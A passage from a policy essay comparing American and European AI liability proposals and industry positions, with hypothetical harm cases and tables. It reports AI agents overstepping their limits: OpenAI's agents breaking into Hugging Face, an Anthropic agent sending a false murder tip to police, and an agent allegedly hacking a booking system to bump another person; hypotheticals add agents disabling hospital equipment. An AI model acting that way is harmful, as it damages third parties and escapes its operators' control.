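The consumer groups' bill is therefore stricter than the one from an organisation worried about extinction. Tsalidis also leaves out compulsory insurance and punitive damages for catastrophes that never happened. The institute has adopted the legal tool that consumer advocates prefer rather than the ones that scholars designed for catastrophes.

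| Proposal | Who may sue | Harms covered | What the plaintiff must prove | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First bill | Users; state and local authorities | Any injury to a user | That the chatbot caused the injury | Compensation; at least $5,000 for privacy or disclosure violations, plus punitive damages if they are reckless and knowing |
| A5607 | Users; the state attorney general | Any injury to a user | That the chatbot caused the injury | Compensation; at least $5,000 for certain violations; civil penalties |
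| AI LEAD Act | Individuals; state and federal attorneys general | Physical, property, financial, reputational and mental harm | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Compensation; court orders; civil penalties in federal cases |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Anyone whom state products liability law allows | Harms that state products liability law recognises | A defect | Compensation, with joint and several liability |

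Newer liability proposals in Congress focus on AI agents that harm third parties, meaning people who neither made, bought nor used the system. By October 1, 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A week later Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue a system's developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

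These proposals respond to a legal gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that act on their own. The senators behind the hacking bill mostly made a deterrence argument. They told a hearing that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, Law360 reported.

### Europe's two directives

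The European Union has already extended its product liability law to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive gives member countries until December 9, 2026 to change their national laws, and covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A manufacturer will owe compensation for a defective AI system even if the manufacturer was not negligent. An injured person can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the injury if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

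The revised directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. One of the Commission's examples was a job applicant discriminated against by an AI recruitment system.

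The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the parties that usually support the Commission's president argued in the European Parliament about whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialists and Greens were in favour, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already had a full set of rules in its AI Act. Parts of that Act have yet to take effect, and rules about how to build a system do not necessarily compensate the people that system hurts.

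Like the American consumer groups, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, made the comparison to an exploding phone charger, but also wanted a new law to cover the testing and development of AI. Covering those stages matters most for accidents that happen before a company has sold anything.

### Four harms

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The chatbot encourages those thoughts, and the teenager survives a suicide attempt with permanent injuries. The People-First bill and A5607 fit this case best, because the victim was a user and would not have to prove carelessness. The AI LEAD Act would also help. It presumes that a danger is not obvious to a child, so the developer would find it harder to excuse the lack of a warning. Its four-year deadline for suing would not start until the teenager turned 18. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply if the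 chatbot ran on a frontier model, but a companion app with a small model of its own might not be covered. The bills about agents would probably not help, since no agent attacked a stranger.

Suppose an employer's screening software learns from past hiring decisions to mark down women and rejects a qualified applicant. She never used a chatbot, so the People-First bill would not help her. The Future of Life Institute's bill excludes models built for a single, well-defined task, which describes many screening tools. The AI LEAD Act comes closest to helping her, because it covers software that makes recommendations and counts financial loss as a harm. But she would have to show that the developer had been careless or that the tool was defective. The Act would also usually release the employer from the case if the developer could pay, which would disappoint advocates who want employers to answer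 for the tools they choose.

Anti-discrimination law is a better route. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The People-First bill and the AI LEAD Act would leave such claims available but not make them much easier.

The third case resembles the Hugging Face breach. During an internal test, a developer's agents break into a software company's servers and copy some files. Nobody is hurt, but the company spends $300,000 investigating and securing its systems. The Hawley-Murphy bill directly addresses this kind of harm, and the CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts appear to cover it too.

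The AI LEAD Act may help less here than it appears to. The headings of its liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general, not companies. A plaintiff claiming defective design must also show that the design was defective when the developer sold or distributed the product, and this developer was still testing. The People-First bill defines a user as a natural person, which excludes a company. European law wouldn't help either, since only people can claim under the revised directive.

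Finally, suppose terrorists trick a model past its safeguards and use it to make a pathogen that kills 50,000 people, none of whom had ever used the model. The AI LEAD Act does not require the victim to be a user and covers products that are dangerous when someone misuses them in a foreseeable way. The Future of Life Institute's bill suits this case even better, because judges would have to consider whether the safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them. If the terrorists had altered the model, the developer would also have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change. The SAFE AI Act draft may not apply, because the model would have done what its users intended. That draft is better suited to a case where an AI agent disables hospitals without anyone telling it to.

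The People-First bill might unintentionally cover these deaths. It defines a user as "any natural person, regardless of age", without requiring that person to have used anything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, a separate bill based on the liability clause, uses the same definition. Read literally, the definition makes a chatbot provider strictly liable to a stranger whom a terrorist kills with the chatbot's help. But the rest of the People-First bill is about people who talk to chatbots, so a court might well refuse to read the clause that way.

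| Proposal | Injured teenager | Rejected applicant | Contained intrusion | 50,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First bill and A5607 | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Possibly | Probably not | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | If it is a frontier model | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | No | No | Yes | Only if caused by hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | If an agent caused them |
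| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | If the model's action was unintended |
| Revised EU directive | Yes | No | No | If the model was defective |

"Yes" in this table means only that victims would have a claim to argue. At $10 million a life, damages for the 50,000 deaths would total $500 billion, which few if any developers could pay. None of the three American texts in the upper rows requires insurance.

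No proposal clearly reaches all four harms. Most proposals were written either for people who use AI or for strangers it attacks, and the rejected applicant is neither. Judged by its contents, the AI LEAD Act has the best claim to be a bridge measure, because it offers something to the teenager, the applicant and the victims of the pathogen. Allowing companies to sue as well would be a simple improvement, though it would not solve the problem of accidents during testing.

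### Who has signed

The People-First bill has the widest documented coalition of supporters. Its 71 listed endorsers are organisations and individuals, including consumer groups, bereaved parents, nurses and farmers. They span the political divide, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Citizens for Decency to the feminist group UltraViolet Action. The list also includes Data & Society and TechEquity, which study or campaign on technology's social effects and roughly represent AI ethics advocates.

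The Alliance for Secure AI also signed, and is the only clear example of an AI safety group in EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, specifically praised the liability standards, but he talked about protecting consumers and children rather than preventing catastrophes. So the group is cooperating with consumer advocates, but on their terms.

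Large civil rights organisations, such as the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, are not on the list. They may have had no reason to join, since the bill does little about discrimination, so their absence doesn't mean they oppose liability. The endorsements also cover limits on advertising and on the use of personal data, so a group could sign mainly for the privacy rules and care little about who pays for injuries.

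Advocates agree more easily when the victim is a child. *The SAFE CHAT Act* (2025), a model bill from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, would let minors or their parents sue. A model text on the website of Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, would also let minors sue over chatbots that break the text's rules. A law limited to children could probably attract more conservatives than the People-First bill, but it would do even less for the victims the other constituencies worry about.

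Public opinion is harder to measure. A 2025 Rutgers University study found that 59% of New Jersey residents favoured strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, according to Giella, who did not give the exact question or the sample size. But someone who wants strict safety rules might still dislike lawsuits, while the White House, according to Stanciuc, prefers lawsuits to new rules. The result therefore shows that many people in the state worry about AI, but not whether they want developers to pay without proof of negligence.

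### Disputes over who pays

The groups' separate bills have much in common. The People-First bill, the AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill would all treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue a developer even if they had no contract with it. The AI LEAD Act and the institute's bill would also stop developers from using contracts to escape liability.

Advocates differ on when businesses that offer another company's AI to users should be liable. Suppose a small clinic licenses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice that causes $400,000 in injuries through no fault of the clinic. Under the People-First bill, the clinic counts as a provider because it makes the chatbot available, so it would be strictly liable along with the developer. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, it would be liable only if its own acts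 or omissions had contributed to the harm. The AI LEAD Act would usually release the clinic but make it liable in the developer's place if the developer had gone bankrupt, so the clinic could owe the full $400,000.

Trout's nuclear-style proposal would go further and make the developer exclusively liable, so an employer would have little reason to check its screening software for bias. AI ethics advocates have good reason to resist exclusive liability in discrimination cases, even if they could accept it for pandemics. A law could apply exclusive liability only when the damage is very large.

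The same distinction might help with liability caps, which none of the three American texts includes. Consumer advocates have no reason to accept a cap when a solvent developer can pay one injured teenager in full, but they might accept a high cap for catastrophes in return for guaranteed insurance. Europe's old products liability directive let countries limit a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items to as little as €70 million. If 50,000 people had died, that would have been €1,400 per death. The revised directive removed this option.

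For many kinds of intentional discrimination at work, US federal law limits combined compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per person, not counting lost pay, even against the largest employers. Applicants generally cannot get these damages if the software's discriminatory effect was unintended. A new AI liability law with no cap could therefore be worth more to ethics advocates than to anyone else, if it covered discrimination.

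### Disputes over proof and harm

Causation is hard to prove in all four cases, but for different reasons. A chatbot company can argue that a teenager was already suicidal. A bill in the New York State Senate would presume that a chatbot contributed to an injury if it encouraged a user to do something self-destructive and the user then did it, though the company could present evidence to the contrary. The presumption would help the teenager's family a great deal, but it would not help anyone in the other three cases.

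If the software had treated the rejected applicant fairly, she might have been one of 20 qualified candidates for a single job, with a 1 in 20 chance of getting it. Tort law normally requires her to show that she would probably have been hired, which she can't do. Yet if the tool did this to 2,000 women, about 100 of them probably missed out on a job because of it. Statistical evidence about the whole group would reveal the harm, even though no individual could prove that she was one of the 100.

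In the pathogen case, it would be hard to establish whether the model made a difference. The terrorists might have used several models as well as textbooks, and each developer would blame the others. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a judge could assume they would have counted against it. The applicant and the teenager would benefit from similar records, so access to evidence may be a better basis for cooperation than any single rule about who must prove causation. The revised European directive also widens access to evidence.

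Some harms would remain outside these laws even with perfect evidence. An applicant may mind being treated as inferior more than losing the salary, but products liability law offers little for an insult to someone's dignity. The AI LEAD Act would cover emotional distress only if it were highly offensive to a reasonable person, and a woman who never learns why the software rejected her may feel no distress. People worried about catastrophe face a similar gap, because the laws would not cover a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. A developer that took a 1% chance of causing the pandemic would owe nothing under the People-First bill, the AI LEAD Act or the institute's own bill if the pandemic did not happen.

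## What industry opposes and what it accepts

All of these bills must overcome opposition from the companies that would pay under them, and those companies want different things. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be the main defendants. Open-weight developers fear liability for harm caused by people who alter their models. Investors want start-ups to be able to compete with larger firms, and trade associations lobby for members who may disagree. Deployers such as hospitals often gain when the developer has to pay, because the injured person might otherwise sue the deployer.

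Since 2024, the largest developers have come to accept and even request safety regulation, but they have been slower to accept new ways for injured people to sue.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or enabling a catastrophe. If a developer broke these rules and someone was hurt, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

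The bill would not have given injured people a new right to sue, although it might have made negligence easier to prove by setting out what developers had to do. Even so, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls liability for catastrophic harm the bill's most controversial provision.

Investors and trade associations were the loudest opponents of California's SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that its liability provisions would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training a model, but many build on larger companies' models and might have lost access to them. Opponents also claimed that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products, which Transformer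 calls misleading. An early draft included a criminal penalty, but it was for lying to the state. Y Combinator argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who abuse AI tools, not those who make them.

Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, told Wiener that the bill would expose open-weight developers to liability they could not bear. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. Wiener replied that California had not waited for Congress to protect data privacy, and that the bill asked companies to run safety tests they had already promised, according to Longterm Wiki.

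Anthropic took a different position, offering in July 2024 to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened, rather than police their safety plans beforehand. The quality of a company's plan would then help to show whether it had taken reasonable care. Two years later, the Trump administration would make a similar argument for less regulation and more reliance on liability.

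Legislators adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions in August. They limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger and removed the criminal penalty. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining an open model responsible for the result, which partly answered Meta's objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, supported the bill, but OpenAI remained opposed.

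Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it applied only to the most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The veto message did not reject liability. A later California Assembly committee analysis quotes Newsom as writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

### SB 53

In 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned from experts. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, whereas a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer $50 million.

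Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had traded away liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

Liability may not be why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. SB 53 also left out the shutdown requirement and the duty to prevent catastrophes, and Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was about which models it covered. Removing liability did not satisfy the opponents. Transformer reported that they now complained, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to let companies comply with California's rules by following European or federal ones instead (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety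 Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

OpenAI changed its position on regulation after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September it endorsed four more California bills, on independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats, according to Forkast. These endorsements show that OpenAI now accepts much more regulation than it did in 2024, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept more lawsuits.

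### Safe harbours and shields

While advocates were trying to extend liability, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill to limit it, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025. It would give developers a safe harbour from civil suits over mistakes their systems make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish details of how the model works and performs, and tell professionals about its known failures. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose the protection.

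Suppose a developer trains a diagnostic model carelessly, and the model misses a patient's tumour. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient could sue only the doctor. If the doctor had relied on the model reasonably, nobody would have to pay. The bill assumes that professionals can catch a model's mistakes. That is plausible for a lawyer checking whether a case exists, but less so for a doctor who uses the model because it can detect things doctors miss.

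The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous medical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it. The safe harbour would protect one part of industry at the expense of another.

OpenAI backed a much broader liability shield in Illinois, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person had done it.

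To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The bill sets no minimum standard for the protocol's safeguards, and a developer could skip these steps for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer could also comply by agreeing to be bound by certain European safety requirements. OpenAI had proposed a similar arrangement to Newsom, but this one would bring protection from lawsuits.

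SB 3444 would have protected developers from the largest claims but left them exposed to smaller ones. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to complete its patient records. The agent breaks into another hospital's network to get missing files and disables equipment there, seriously injuring 99 patients. Damages average $500,000 per patient. The developer had published a protocol and followed it, but had designed its tests carelessly. Under ordinary negligence law, it could owe $49.5 million. If the agent had injured 100 patients, the developer would owe nothing under the bill.

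The cap on American nuclear operators' liability is paired with compulsory insurance and a common fund, neither of which SB 3444 required. Weil told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible". Lior said the law does not typically consider a company's state of mind when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. OpenAI said it supported the bill's approach because it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

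Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI later disavowed the shield, according to a report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026), and joined Anthropic in endorsing a stronger safety bill, SB 315. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

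In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, the White House recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). It also advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits, according to The Fulcrum, though states could still enforce their own laws protecting children and consumers.

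The framework is advice to Congress, so it does not shield anyone from liability yet. If Congress followed it and terrorists killed people with a model's help, the victims' families might have no claim against the developer under state law, even if the developer had been careless about its safeguards. Hugging Face's position would be different because no outsider misused OpenAI's agents.

### Regulation without private lawsuits

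The Illinois dispute made Anthropic look like a supporter of liability and OpenAI like an opponent, but both then endorsed SB 315, which gave victims little. The bill started out as SB 3261, which Munis described as making developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The final law instead requires independent audits and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it expressly rules out private lawsuits under the statute, as does New York's frontier AI law. California's law leaves civil penalties to its attorney general but has no such express bar.

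People can still bring ordinary tort claims in all three states, but if a developer ignores its own safety framework, only the state, not the people harmed, can penalize it for that violation. OpenAI has endorsed this approach as the basis for a national standard and calls the strategy "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

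Anthropic's draft federal bill takes a similar approach, requiring developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). It would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ghaffary reports descriptions of the bill from Anthropic and Politico, and neither includes a rule about compensating victims.

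The bill could still affect liability through preemption. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic considered this wording "not precise enough" and planned to rewrite it. If the new wording covered state tort law, Anthropic's bill could block the kind of lawsuit the company had defended in Illinois. A savings clause would prevent that.

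In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Plaintiffs could cite these duties as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but developers could also use them to blame the other three parties. Meanwhile, OpenAI's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the Florida State University suit. A company can sincerely want regulation and still fight every claim for damages, so it is useful to check its policy papers against its lawyers' arguments.

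### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He suggested that governments would have to help coordinate the slowdown and make safety standards legally binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument. The Trump administration and its allies answered that the companies should slow down by themselves and pay for any harm they caused.

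David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an exemption from competition law and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired a presidential council on science and technology.

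In a CNBC interview on September 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI companies of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Bessent also told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported.

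As Pringle describes it, Amodei's essay asked for binding standards, not immunity. But Sacks's worry about approval has some basis in American law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state tort claims over its safety, because the medical device statute expressly preempted them. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label even though federal regulators had approved the label. Whether approval of an AI model would protect its developer would therefore depend largely on how Congress wrote the law.

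Bessent's example is a weak argument for relying on liability alone, because extinction is an uninsurable risk. Bessent also pointed out that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted, but a company that does so alone may lose customers to a rival that has too few assets to pay damages and therefore less reason to slow down.

Existing law may not cover the incidents that prompted the debate. Stanciuc reported that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts by itself. Calo told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regarded AI as socially useful. Claims under existing law would therefore usually rest on negligence. Eastland (2026) adds in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish how careful developers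 must be.

The administration has also begun to make demands that resemble regulation. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded on October 9 that companies must immediately disclose such incidents and remedy any harm. Kahn considered this the closest the administration had come to imposing a mandate on AI companies, but Eastland notes that the force did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed.

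The March framework and the September statements conflict less than they first appear to. The framework would protect a developer when someone else misuses its model, whereas Bessent's main example was the Hugging Face breach, for which he held OpenAI's management responsible. But the administration would have to choose between them if a criminal used a carelessly protected model to attack a hospital. Liability for what a model generates would cover that attack, but the framework would tell states not to hold the developer liable.

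Altman also floated a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It might help victims by removing the need to prove intent or negligence, or it might create a safe harbour by listing the precautions a developer must take to avoid liability. OpenAI had supported the Illinois shield only months earlier, which is a reason to wait for the details before treating Altman's idea as support for stricter liability.

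### With, instead of, or in exchange for regulation

People who say they support liability may want very different laws. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wants both liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he objects that Sacks and the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale make a reasonable case for liability and then use it to argue against regulation. The investor Mark Cuban made a related point when he replied that Sacks was assuming someone would pass new laws on AI or work out how to apply the old ones.

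The RISE Act and SB 3444 offer companies protection from liability in exchange for regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) calls liability a "stick" and this kind of immunity a "carrot". Companies that do not fear lawsuits might be more open about what they do, which would help regulators prevent accidents. ARI also discusses a "net", a no-fault scheme that would compensate victims quickly.

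The table applies the three positions to the hospital accident, now with 120 injured patients and $60 million in losses.

| Position | Before the accident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Liability added to regulation | Regulators could require better tests | Patients could sue the developer, and the state could fine it |
| Liability in place of regulation | The developer would decide which tests to run | Patients could sue the developer, probably by proving negligence |
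| Protection in exchange for regulation, as in SB 3444 | The developer would publish a safety protocol and follow it | Patients could not recover from the developer, but might sue the hospital that used the agent |

A developer that wanted to pay as little as possible would choose the third arrangement. Failing that, it might prefer existing liability law to strict liability plus regulation, because patients often cannot afford to prove that a developer was careless. Sacks and Lonsdale are investors as well as commentators, so their support for existing law does not show that investors would accept a law that made suing easier.

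### Industry's arguments

Companies and their allies object that court awards can be unpredictable and very large. Kahneman and colleagues found that jurors' awards do vary erratically, which is a strong argument against leaving punitive damages for catastrophes to a jury. It is a weaker argument against compensation for medical bills and lost wages, which are much easier to measure. Legislators could also make liability more predictable without abolishing it, for example by defining the developer's duties in a statute, or by capping liability and creating a fund for losses above the cap. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would give developers certainty but would not create such a fund.

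Another argument is that users control what a model does. A developer that has built good safeguards has a fair complaint if a court makes it pay for a determined criminal's actions. But users often have less control than this argument suggests. Axios reported that an Australian man asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class without being told to.

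Developers sometimes make business customers bear risks that those customers don't control. In a summary of a model strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) repeats its objection to contracts that push liability onto smaller companies. It also argues that victims should not have to prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, a stricter position than its product liability bill takes. Courts can divide responsibility according to fault, but the law on AI agents is still unsettled. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

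Evidence on whether liability slows innovation is mixed. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, perhaps because healthcare providers then had less reason to buy safer equipment. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after a surge in lawsuits against companies that supplied plastics for the implants, although those companies kept inventing new plastics.

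The second study is more worrying for AI, because many businesses build products from a general-purpose model, as they do from plastic. If liability led developers to stop supplying hospitals, patients could lose useful tools. But a plastics company gives up little revenue by refusing to sell to the few customers who make implants, while AI developers might lose more by abandoning medicine. Also, not every developer opposes slower progress anymore, since Amodei has publicly called for it.

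The remaining argument is that liability would help foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones. But liability usually depends on where a company does business or causes harm, not where it is headquartered. According to Longterm Wiki, Wiener pointed out that SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving to another state. American companies that sell AI in Europe will also face Europe's revised product liability rules, whatever Congress does.

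The argument is stronger when a foreign developer gives its model away and has no assets in the United States. An American company could face claims that its competitor can safely ignore. Exempting American developers would remove this disadvantage but leave the victims of both companies without compensation. Compulsory insurance for businesses that host or deploy powerful models would give some of those victims a defendant who can pay, wherever the developer is based.

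## Whether liability is a no-regret measure

Industry's objections show that AI companies expect liability to cost them money, but a policy can cost companies money and still benefit society. Supporters can reply that governments would be glad to have liability rules whether AI turned out to be dangerous or safe. In climate policy, such measures are called "no-regret" measures.

In the early 1990s, governments disagreed about how much to spend on preventing climate change, whose size scientists could not yet predict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, defined "no regrets" measures in its second assessment report (1995). These are measures whose benefits other than limiting climate change, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air, at least equal their cost to society. If insulating a house costs $1,000 and saves $1,300 in fuel, the owner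 will not regret it even if the climate stays the same. By the same test, a no-regret AI policy would have to be worth its cost even if AI never threatened a catastrophe.

### Robust, shared and unopposed measures

Writers on AI policy use "no-regret", and related terms such as "low-regret" and "common ground", more loosely. They may mean that a measure is robust (worth having in every plausible future), shared (serves every constituency's own aims) or unopposed (has no organised opponents). The table gives three invented examples.

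| Measure | Net benefit to society if AI is safe | Net benefit to society if AI is dangerous | Constituencies that gain | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside audits | $10 million | $900 million | All except industry | Industry |
| Taxpayer-funded backup computers for hospitals | −$40 million | $800 million | All | None |
| Voluntary safety pledge | −$1 million | −$1 million | None | None |

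The audits are robust, because society gains either way, but industry would lose money and oppose them. The backup computers offer something to every constituency, including contracts for technology companies, but taxpayers would waste $40 million if no attack comes. The pledge takes up staff time and changes nothing, so nobody opposes it. A constituency might also oppose a measure that would help it, perhaps because it distrusts the government that would run the programme.

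### If AI turns out to be safe

The argument that liability is robust starts from the fact that companies should owe damages only when their systems cause harm. A licensing system that costs $200 million a year, by contrast, costs that much whether or not AI hurts anyone. If AI systems cause $200 million in injuries, a liability rule makes the companies responsible pay that amount to the victims, which transfers the money rather than using it up.

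Liability also doesn't require governments to predict harm, because a court can wait to see what harm a system does. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that traditional risk assessment needs estimates of how likely and how severe an event would be, which are hard to make for many AI risks. They recommend making society more resilient instead. Weil and Arnold, in comments on California's AI policy (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), argued that liability suits conditions of uncertainty if it is correctly scoped.

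This argument applies to compensation for injuries, but not to every liability proposal. Compulsory insurance, for example, would make companies pay before anyone was hurt. In the earlier example, an insurer that feared a 1% annual chance of losing $20 billion would charge at least $200 million a year. If the model was harmless, that premium might keep a useful product off the market.

Punitive damages for uninsurable risks are a weaker candidate for a no-regret measure. Suppose a harmless system has a minor accident that had a 50% chance of happening, and a jury wrongly concludes that the system also had a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. Under Weil's formula, the award would be $160 billion. These damages also fail the climate policy definition of no-regret, because their main purpose is to prevent the catastrophe. They could still be a good idea, but only for someone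 who thinks the risk is real.

Even ordinary compensation has drawbacks, because courts make mistakes and lawyers and expert witnesses have to be paid. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Patients received money in 28% of the cases where the reviewers found an injury but no medical error. They received nothing in 27% of the cases where an error had injured them. For every dollar of compensation, the system spent 54 cents on administration, including lawyers, experts and courts.

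At that rate, paying $100 million in compensation for AI injuries would cost another $54 million. Liability would be worth this if it prevented enough injuries, or if people thought compensating victims was worth the money in itself. Strict liability might make each case cheaper, but it would allow more people to sue.

AI has already injured people, so some benefits of liability do not depend on forecasts. The families suing over chatbots would gain from a workable right to compensation even if no AI system ever became capable of causing a catastrophe.

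### Evidence from medicine, vaccines and small planes

AI law is too new to show whether liability prevents enough harm to justify its costs. Other industries offer evidence from periods when legislators cut liability or when it grew quickly.

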